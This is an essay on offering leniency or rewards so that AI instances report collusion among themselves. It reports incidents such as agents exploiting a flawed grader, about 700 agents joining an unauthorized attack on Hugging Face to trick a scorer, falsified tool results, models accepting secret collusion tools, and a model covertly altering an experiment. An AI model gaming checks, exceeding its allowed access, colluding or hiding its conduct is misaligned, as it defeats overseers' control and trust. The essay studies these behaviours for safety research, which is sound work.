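Sharing a penalty has a similar effect. All instances of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so evidence that one is misaligned counts against the rest. If the developer responds by retraining the model, the copy that reported loses as much as its twin. The table compares these cases. Where a copy's loss depends on its twin's choice, the table assumes that the twin is equally likely to report or stay silent.

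| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interests, twin's choice independent | 26 | 10 | Report |
| Separate interests, twin certain to match | 12 | 20 | Silence |
| One shared goal, total cost if both do the same | 24 | 40 | Silence |
| Separate interests, penalty on every copy after a report | 26 | 40 | Silence |

An instance may also have little to lose. If it stops running when its task ends, shutting it down an hour early is a weak threat. A threat to retrain the model matters only to an instance that cares what later instances will do.

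### Many copies and different models

A large group of copies has more potential informants than a cartel. If each of 100 instances has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. An instance that expects another to report has good reason to report first. But if the copies all make the same decision, there is a 1 percent chance that all report and a 99 percent chance that none does, so the developer gains little from large numbers unless the copies differ.

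Instances of different models are more like separate firms. They are trained differently, so they are less likely to share an unintended goal, and one can't predict the other's choice from its own. A developer can also retrain one model and leave the other alone, which makes a pardon more valuable. Each model could then have less to lose by reporting the other, even if its own instances never report one another.

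This advantage could be smaller than it looks. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so separate models may reason alike or have similar goals. They may also cooperate because each gains from it, as competing firms do in a cartel.

### One hundred instances and a flawed grader

In a study that Google DeepMind researchers published in September 2026, some instances of Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to others' cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how 100 instances tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They could post on a public board, message one another and read every proof that an automatic grader had accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating, on penalty of a score of zero.

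The group had honestly solved 37 problems when one instance found a flaw in the grader. Others copied the trick from the library of accepted proofs, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the remaining 34.

| What the instance did | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected to the cheating or reported it | 24% |
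| Never noticed | 62% |

Nobody had asked for reports or offered a reward for them, yet of the 38 instances that noticed the cheating, more objected than cheated. Some warned others privately or filed bug reports. One wrote in its journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organizers restored integrity.

The objectors were more like a cartel's competitors than its members. Each problem went permanently to the first instance to submit an accepted proof, so cheaters were taking problems from honest instances. The objectors had not cheated, so they needed no pardon. Two other instances were more like leniency applicants. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, prover-zeta and prover-iota took part in the cheating and also submitted technical reports of the flaw with suggested fixes. But they reported the flaw rather than other cheaters, and no one had promised them immunity.

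The split also gives some evidence of how closely copies match. If a cheater had guessed that another instance aware of the flaw also cheated, it would have been right 35 percent of the time. If an objector had guessed that another such instance also objected, it would have been right 62 percent of the time. Both figures are well below the 83 percent that would make silence the better choice in the reporting game. However, the instances had different mathematical personas and learned of the flaw at different moments, so two copies that receive the same private offer at the same time would probably match more closely.

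The threatened penalty failed because no one enforced it. After seeing the grader accept its peers' cheats, one instance concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Honest instances also saw the supply of problems shrink, and some started cheating. Hammond's requirement that companies fear detection seems to apply here too. The objectors' reports did not stop the cheating either, because nobody read them until the run was over and instances could not remove a false proof.

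The Next Web reports that the behavior recurred in independent runs, though the percentages describe only one.

### Who stayed out of the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, instances of OpenAI's models cooperated far more fully. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that included many impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for information that would help them trick the test's scoring system.

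Most of the other 500 or so agents had not refused to take part. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them took part, so at most about 53 of the other 500 came from that group. The rest had reached the board later or were no longer active there when the attack began.

METR describes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. Others joined but limited what they would do. One vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The other agent dropped the plan. More often, ethical doubts did not change what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

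METR also searched the agents' transcripts, about 1,300 in all, for any in which an agent considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, but none of those agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead.

Nobody had offered these agents anything for reporting, so the incident does not test a leniency offer, but it does show how weak the conditions for a race can be. The agents shared discoveries freely, including some that were no use for their own tasks, and METR did not notice any agents free-riding on the others' work. Explicit trades were rare. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. One of these agents reasoned, "Our own utility maybe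 already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Such agents seem to have given their partners' success a good deal of weight, though not necessarily out of loyalty. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer and only 21 as mentioning helping their peers, but METR had no time to check these labels closely. Several agents that made sacrifices also believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little of their own to lose.

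About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI afterwards deactivated the research model and barred its researchers from using it. If the agent that stayed out was an instance of that model, as most of the agents were, its refusal did not prevent the deactivation. OpenAI may have had good reasons for deactivating the model, but a copy that expected such a response would gain nothing from reporting unless the developer had promised a different one.

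Several differences between the DeepMind and OpenAI cases could explain the contrast. The Gemini instances were competing for a fixed supply of problems and had a tool for complaints. Each OpenAI agent had its own task, so one agent's success did not hurt the others, and no one had pointed them to a channel for reporting misconduct. The models also came from different developers. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but rivalry is a plausible one because it gave the Gemini instances a separate reason to stop the cheats.

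### Secret deals between models

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve language models a secret advantage in four-player games. One tool was a private channel to a partner, and the other gave both partners hidden strategic advice. In the standard offer, they told the model that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. A model could refuse without penalty, and an alliance formed only if the chosen partner also agreed.

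Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. But when the offer described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the advice 49 percent of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the advice 90 percent of the time.

The instructions also affected some models' choices. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100 to 14 percent, though it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100 percent to 24 percent for the advice and to 68 percent for the channel. The eight models that the researchers did not access through a provider's online service accepted or refused exactly as before.

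GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner in 97 percent of the secret advice offers it accepted, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 3 percent of those offers led to an alliance. In the laboratory cartels of Hinloopen and Soetevent, one person's refusal to talk was likewise enough to block collusion. But a refusal prevents only the alliance that the refuser would have joined. GPT-4.1 could have found a more willing partner, and the procedure included no authority to whom Claude could report the invitation.

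In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were supposed to cooperate on work such as scheduling meetings, assigning software tasks and allocating hospital patients. The researchers gave some agents a secret channel and measured how far the group's result fell short of the best possible one. Most models showed a tendency to collude.

The agents' messages did not always match their actions. Instances of Kimi-K2 often discussed colluding and then chose actions that did not collude, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Messages between instances of GPT-4.1-mini showed little sign of collusion, but a coalition of them increased its advantage by 18.5 percent over the baseline. A developer that relied on messages to check a report could therefore punish a harmless plan and miss a harmful one. In antitrust cases, by contrast, the agreement alone is often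 enough to convict.

### Do agents favor their own kind?

There is little evidence on whether agents cooperate more with their own copies. METR noticed that agents on the message board often immediately understood one another's extremely terse messages, and suggested that this may be because they were instances of the same or similar AIs. A shared way of reasoning could make a joint plan easier to form and harder for people to follow. But GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the research model, so cooperation was not limited to copies of one model.

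METR's own method raises a related concern. Its investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. These instances often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the instance had lied but could not rule it out. A tendency to side with any writer would produce the same error, so this does not prove that the model favors its own kind.

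In the choices Zeng and Rudzicz report for the commercial models, each model picked a partner from a different developer. The DeepMind run used instances of only one model. None of these results compares how an agent treats a copy with how it treats a different model under the same rules. A direct test would offer an agent the same deal with a copy and with a different model, tell it which partner it had, and let it report that partner.

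### What a model with hidden goals might do differently

The agents in these studies were mostly trying to finish a task or win a game. METR found that they tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer but seldom seemed focused on deceiving people. A model hiding long-term goals would still have those goals to protect after the task ended, so it might cooperate more closely with its copies than these agents did. It might instead avoid cooperating openly, because a message board leaves evidence.

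Such a model may also behave well because it suspects a test. One of the Gemini objectors guessed that the researchers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The guess was wrong, since the researchers had set out to study collaboration. But an instance that believes it is being tested may report cheating to look good, so its report is weak evidence of what it would do when it thought nobody was checking.

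Gemini 3.1 Pro has behaved less openly elsewhere. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that the model had secretly altered an AI experiment it objected to. It let the run appear successful and admitted the change only when someone asked directly. Other models intervened without permission but said so. A model that protests openly in one setting may therefore act covertly in another, so the 24 percent of objectors in the DeepMind study cannot be taken as a measure of the model's honesty in general.

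The records may also be misleading. METR could tell why the agents joined the attack because it could read their written reasoning. But at least 96 of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials aimed at fooling the scorer. A model that wanted to hide its goals from people could be more careful, and it might leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning.

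Silence is just as hard to interpret, because there may be no plot or every instance may be hiding it. Researchers could train a model to hide a goal they chose, so that they know there is something to report, and then offer its instances leniency. This would show whether those instances confess, but not whether a model that had acquired its goal by accident, and kept it through training meant to remove it, would respond the same way.

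## How could a race-to-confess offer to several AI systems be designed?

Copies of one model may stay silent together because they reason alike or share a goal, so a pardon for the first to report may not be enough. Researchers have proposed adding a payment, making the offer in a way that keeps the copies from coordinating, or placing informants among them. Only one of the four main proposals includes experiments on language models.

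### Four proposals

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an offer to a schemer, a misaligned AI that hides its goals and secretly works against its developer. It concerns schemers with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting control of the future. Such an AI gains little by staying hidden, because a more capable model will soon replace it and may well have different goals. The developer would pay the AI to demonstrate its misalignment, end its sabotage and share what it knows, including security holes and any secret signals its copies use to collude when one monitors another. The money would go to a foundation that acts for the AI. Redwood Research argues for the offer but doesn't test it. Payment doesn't depend on being first, so the offer would not start a race unless the developer limited payment to early confessors.

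Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) apply leniency to AI systems more directly in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. The first agent to leave a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape sanctions, and later ones would get less leniency. The sanctions could be lower scores, the loss of tools or communication channels, or exclusion from the system. The paper also proposes whistleblower agents. Some would work alongside the other agents and claim a bounty for flagging, say, a pattern of bids that real competitors would be unlikely to produce, while others would only watch. This paper, too, argues for its design without testing it in experiments.

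Banerjee (2023), in *A Mechanism for Destabilizing Cartels*, proposes that online marketplaces insure any seller whose pricing algorithm undercuts a cartel against the price war that follows. Suppose two sellers would charge $5 and $5.50 in competition but have settled on $8 and $8.50. The first cuts its price to $6 and sells 20 units, for $120. The second retaliates by cutting to $5.50. The first then matches that price and sells only 10 units, but the marketplace adds $6.50 to each sale, which brings the first seller's revenue back to $120. Each seller now wants to be the first to cut, so both drop to competitive prices at once, and the marketplace pays nothing because no one retaliates.

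Banerjee proves this for a broad class of cartel strategies, however much the sellers value future profits, as long as the marketplace commits to the rule. The proof covers a market with stable costs. If costs fell, honest sellers might cut their prices one after another and collect the payments by accident. Sellers that trade on several marketplaces could also punish a price cutter on a marketplace that offers no protection.

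The fourth proposal, *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is for robots and other agents that share a physical workspace. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent in a plot can report it anonymously before the others carry it out, by putting down a second deposit. The system's manager then watches the accused agents. If they act as the report predicted, they lose their deposits to the reporter. If they don't, the reporter loses its own. Liu and colleagues prove that reporting has a higher payoff than colluding when the deposits are large enough, assuming that agents care only about their payoffs and that the manager is honest.

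They also tested the scheme with ten simulated agents that ran on Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek models and earned 100 for each task. Without a deposit, the agents always colluded. At the least random setting, a deposit of 1,000 stopped the Gemini agents from colluding, but the DeepSeek agents stopped only at 2,000. At the most random setting, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to stop nearly all collusion by every model.

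In a small trial with real machines, a robot arm offered a robot car a share of its profit for blocking a second arm, and the car invited bids from both. Under the deposit scheme, the models declined to collude, and some looked for chances to report. The researchers had set the agents' objectives and payoffs, so the results show that current models respond to such incentives, but not how a model with hidden goals of its own would.

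| Proposal | Who gets the offer | What the first to report or leave gains | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with a schemer | A model, through one of its instances | Payment into a foundation | Argument only |
| Leniency for agents | Every agent on a platform | Immunity, with less for later reporters | Argument only |
| Insurance against a price war | Every seller on a marketplace | A guarantee of its earlier revenue | Proof in a model |
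| Deposits and anonymous reports | Every agent in the system | The other plotters' deposits | Proof in a model, simulations, a small robot trial |

### Who receives the offer, and when

An offer to one instance is easy to make, but the instance usually keeps no memory of it after the conversation ends, and the offer does not reach other instances. Redwood Research suggests summarizing the deal in later instances' instructions or training the model on documents that describe it. Training extends the offer to the whole model, which suits a penalty such as retraining that affects every instance.

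A regulator could also make the offer to developers, for example by waiving penalties for the first company to report that its agents had colluded with another company's. Unlike an AI, a company can own money, sign contracts and go to court. The offer would give developers a reason to look for collusion, but it would give the agents no reason to reveal it. Idowu and colleagues add that responsibility may be unclear when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third runs the platform.

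A developer can control the timing of an offer better than an antitrust authority can. It can pause all the instances, cut the channels between them and make the offer to each one separately at the same moment, so none can warn the others. Redwood Research recommends making offers regularly, because an AI is unlikely to propose a deal unprompted. Regular offers also keep an instance from taking each one as a sign that the developer has found something.

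But identical copies are most likely to stay silent together when they get the same question at the same time. The developer could give each copy different information about the investigation, the way a dawn raid leaves firms knowing different things. It could also include a different model in the group. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a proposal for paying AIs that cooperate, likewise recommends making different AIs' decisions less correlated.

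### How large the reward must be

In the earlier example of two copies with one goal and a penalty of 40 each, the expected total penalty is 24 if both stay silent and 40 if one reports. The reward for reporting must therefore be worth more than 16 to the shared goal, whichever copy receives it.

The amount depends on what the developer does to the copies after a report.

| After a report | Cost to the shared goal | The reward must exceed |
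|---|---|---|
| The developer pardons both copies | 0 | Nothing needed |
| It pardons only the reporter | 40 | 16 |
| It penalizes both | 80 | 56 |

Pardoning both copies requires the smallest reward to get a confession, but it gives them little reason to avoid plotting, since they can always confess once an investigation opens. Penalizing both, as a developer would by retraining the model, means offering a larger reward. Better detection reduces the reward needed. If the chance of conviction without a report rose from 30 to 50 percent, the expected loss from staying silent would be 40, and any reward would be enough if the reporter went unpunished.

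With ten copies, silence leads to a loss of 120 and a report leads to a loss of 360, so the reward for reporting must exceed 240. Breaking up a larger group with one goal therefore takes a larger reward, while in a cartel each extra member is another firm that might confess to save itself.

The reward must also be something the AI values and the developer can safely give. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause the AI cares about, but not resources the AI could use to seize power. It proposes basing the amount on what people would pay to learn that a particular AI is misaligned, which could be tens of thousands of dollars or more. Such offers suit an AI whose goals take few resources to satisfy, but may not appeal much to one that always wants more.

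The same proposal gives a formula for when an AI should prefer payment to helping other AIs take over. Suppose an AI values a takeover at 100 and the payment at 10, and believes people would stay in control half the time if it refused to cooperate. The promise of payment is then worth 5 to it. If its cooperation would raise people's chances by 1 percentage point, it gives up 1 percent of the difference between 100 and 10, or 0.9, so it should accept. If the increase would be 10 points, it gives up 9 and should refuse. The offer is therefore most attractive to an AI that has little effect on the outcome, though people also gain less from that AI's help.

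Penalties can reduce the reward needed, but experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest they don't replace it. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward for reporting raised the ChatGPT agents' collusion rate from 53 to 67 percent. Without the reward, DeepSeek's rate climbed back to 53 percent even at a deposit of 4,000.

### What counts as proof

A reward also attracts reports of plots that don't exist. Suppose the reward is 16 and an agent loses 10 if the developer rejects its report. If an invented report passes the checks with probability p, its expected value is 16p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 10/26, or about 38 percent. The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't care what happens to the copy it accuses. Copies that share a goal have less reason to lie, since an accepted accusation would set that goal back by 40.

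A reward of 56, the amount needed when the developer penalizes both copies, lowers the threshold to 15 percent. To bring it back to 38 percent, the developer would have to raise the penalty for a rejected report to 35, which would also deter truthful agents with incomplete evidence. Better checks are therefore more useful than heavier penalties, because they discourage false reports without discouraging true ones.

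Some confessions are easy to check, because a developer can test whether a security hole exists or whether a secret signal makes another copy hide something. A prediction of what the other agents will do next, as in the deposit scheme, is also good evidence, because innocent agents are unlikely to fulfil it by chance. But if the plotters call off the plan, a truthful reporter loses its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that plotters often demand collateral from one another, and that those who withdrew would forfeit it to the reporter. This protects the reporter only if the plotters did demand collateral.

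Evidence about an AI's reasoning is harder to assess. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may offer only a summary, a probability or internal data that no one can interpret. If each check is slow and expensive, many false reports could overwhelm the system.

The deposit scheme also pays nothing for reports made after a plot has caused harm, so that no agent can profit from both the plot and exposing it. As a result, a developer learns less about plots that have already succeeded. Antitrust authorities do reward such reports, and many of their best cases concern cartels that had run for years.

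Anonymity encourages agents to report because it protects them from retaliation. When Liu and colleagues removed anonymity at a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63 to 85 percent. Their method uses a ring signature, which proves cryptographically that a message came from someone in a group without showing who. In a system of ten agents, an outsider has a one in ten chance of guessing the reporter. The protection is weakest when few agents knew of the plot. If only two knew and one reported it, the other would know who had done so.

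### Paying the first, by rank, or for agreement

The deposit scheme rewards only the first valid report, which gives the strongest reason to hurry. Idowu and colleagues prefer a reward that falls with time, as the EU's does, which could bring in a second witness. In antitrust, however, a discount for later reporters makes it safer to wait.

Being first may also mean less among AI systems. Instances that get an offer at the same moment could answer within seconds of one another, so the order might depend on chance or on how long each one reasoned. A developer could instead set a deadline and treat all reports received before it as equally early. Each instance would still have to decide without knowing what the others had said.

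The developer could pay only when independent reports agree. Suppose an invented report of a plot passes the checks half the time, often enough to make inventing one profitable. If the developer also requires a matching report from another copy of the system, and invented reports match one time in ten, the chance of payment falls to at most 5 percent, and inventing a plot loses money on average.

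However, this rule weakens the race. A truthful copy that thinks the other has an even chance of reporting would expect to receive the reward only half as often, so it may do better to stay silent. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the full reward for any report it can verify and adding a bonus if another report matches. Agreement between two different models would be better evidence than agreement between copies, which might invent the same story because they reason alike.

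Agents might also take turns plotting and reporting to collect the rewards, a fraud that Chen and Rey worried about in cartels. Banerjee considers a version in which sellers stage two small price cuts and share the payments, but argues that it would fail because no court would enforce an illegal agreement to share. This argument holds for rival sellers but not for copies with one goal, which don't need to share the money because any copy would spend it the same way. The reward for a report should therefore be smaller than the total penalty on the other copies. With two copies, a penalty of 40 and a reward just above 16, the pair would lose about 24 on each staged plot.

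### An AI can be reset or copied

Idowu and colleagues warn that a threat of future punishment has little effect on an agent that someone can easily reset, copy or modify. A developer whose model is sanctioned could release a slightly altered version with a clean record. There is no agreed standard for when a modified model counts as a new one.

A deposit partly solves this problem because the agent pays before it does anything wrong. If it breaks the rules, the system keeps the deposit, and a fresh copy would have to pay again. The problem is also smaller for a developer dealing with its own models, since it knows which copies it is running. Rewards need a lasting record. Redwood Research proposes that the foundation make sure someone keeps the model's weights and important conversations, so that people can still identify the AI they owe.

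### It may not know that it is colluding

An algorithm can learn to keep prices high without any internal representation of an agreement, in which case it has nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues argue that leniency assumes an intention such a system may lack.

Banerjee's approach avoids the difficulty because it rewards a price cut instead of a confession. A later version of his work protects the price cutter with advance orders from customers. In its example, the cartel price is 1.80 and the cost is 1. Buyers commit half their demand for five periods to any seller that supplies them at 1.56. A seller that accepts earns 0.38 in each period of the price war that follows, compared with 0.20 without the orders. The pricing algorithms in the accompanying simulation cannot see the order book and respond only to the profits it brings. Banerjee cautions that greater protection may not steadily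 reduce collusion among algorithms that are still learning.

This method works only if the operator can measure the outcome, such as a price. For other kinds of unintended collusion, the developer would have to rely on monitoring or on whistleblower agents that look for suspicious patterns. A race-to-confess offer is useful mainly against plots that the agents could describe.

### It may doubt the promise

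An AI has good reasons to distrust an offer. Developers routinely test models with invented scenarios, and some researchers train models to believe false facts. An AI also can't sue if the developer breaks a promise, so the published terms and court rulings that protect leniency applicants would not protect it.

The reward needed rises quickly when the AI systems doubt the developer's promise. Suppose the two copies with one goal think there is an 80 percent chance that the developer will keep its promise, and expect it to penalize both if it doesn't. The reward must then exceed 30 instead of 16. A developer can't simply keep raising its offer, because, as Redwood Research notes, implausibly generous terms are hard to believe.

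Redwood Research's main remedy is the foundation, whose trustees would be legally bound, as far as the law allows, to act for the AIs, so an AI would not have to trust the developer alone. Developers could also agree never to lie in messages that carry a special marker only they can produce. They should pay at once when they can verify what the AI has done, which would build a record for later models to learn from.

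A small bounty tournament in May 2025 was an attempt to start such a record. It offered a range of models shares of $100 for reporting their own misalignment and asked how they wanted to use the money. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for donations to AI alignment research, and the organizers made one through a public cryptocurrency payment. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for tests of its own biases, and the organizers ran one. The tournament shows that people can keep small promises to AI systems, but it is unknown whether this would persuade a model with far more at stake.

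### It may not keep its own promise

A misaligned AI could take the payment and keep plotting. One instance might accept a deal that other instances ignore, either because they never learned of it or because the model behaves differently in different settings. Redwood Research would therefore start by seeking help that people can verify immediately, such as a working demonstration of a security hole. It would hold back most of the payment until better tools can show whether the AI had sabotaged its work or withheld ideas. The delayed payment would also give the AI a reason to want people to remain in control.

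Delayed payment is a weak incentive for an AI that puts little value on the future. At a discount factor of 0.9 per period, a payment of 100 due in 20 periods is worth only about 12 today. Immediate payment solves that problem but leaves the developer with no leverage over the AI afterwards. The best design is probably to pay immediately for evidence and later for good conduct.

### Training may teach it to confess falsely

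*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* warns that rewarding confession in training would push a model to say it is misaligned whether or not it is. Confessions would then not help the developer tell misaligned models from aligned ones. The proposal therefore keeps the reward outside training, as a payment that appeals to goals the AI already has.

The 2025 tournament used payments of this kind, and most models reported no misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4 observed that the offer gave it a reason to invent a fault. The two Gemini models did report themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's evidence included its tendency to make up facts and its interest in the bounty itself, which it described as a subtle form of scheming. The organizers accepted the reports as valid but minor. The results are weak evidence about a race because the rewards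 were tiny, no model faced a penalty, and the offer didn't ask about accomplices. They do show that a model can present ordinary flaws as misalignment when offered payment.

In late 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answers with a confession, a separate report on whether it had kept to its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. The model often admitted to misconduct that its answer had concealed, and its honesty improved modestly with training.

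This avoids the main danger because a model gets no reward for inventing a fault if the judge recognizes the invention. The judge can do that when the confession is about something the model did in the conversation, such as breaking an instruction. It has much less evidence when a model confesses to a hidden goal, or to a plan with another copy that neither has carried out yet. If the judge makes mistakes in those cases, training could teach the model to give whatever confession the judge finds convincing.
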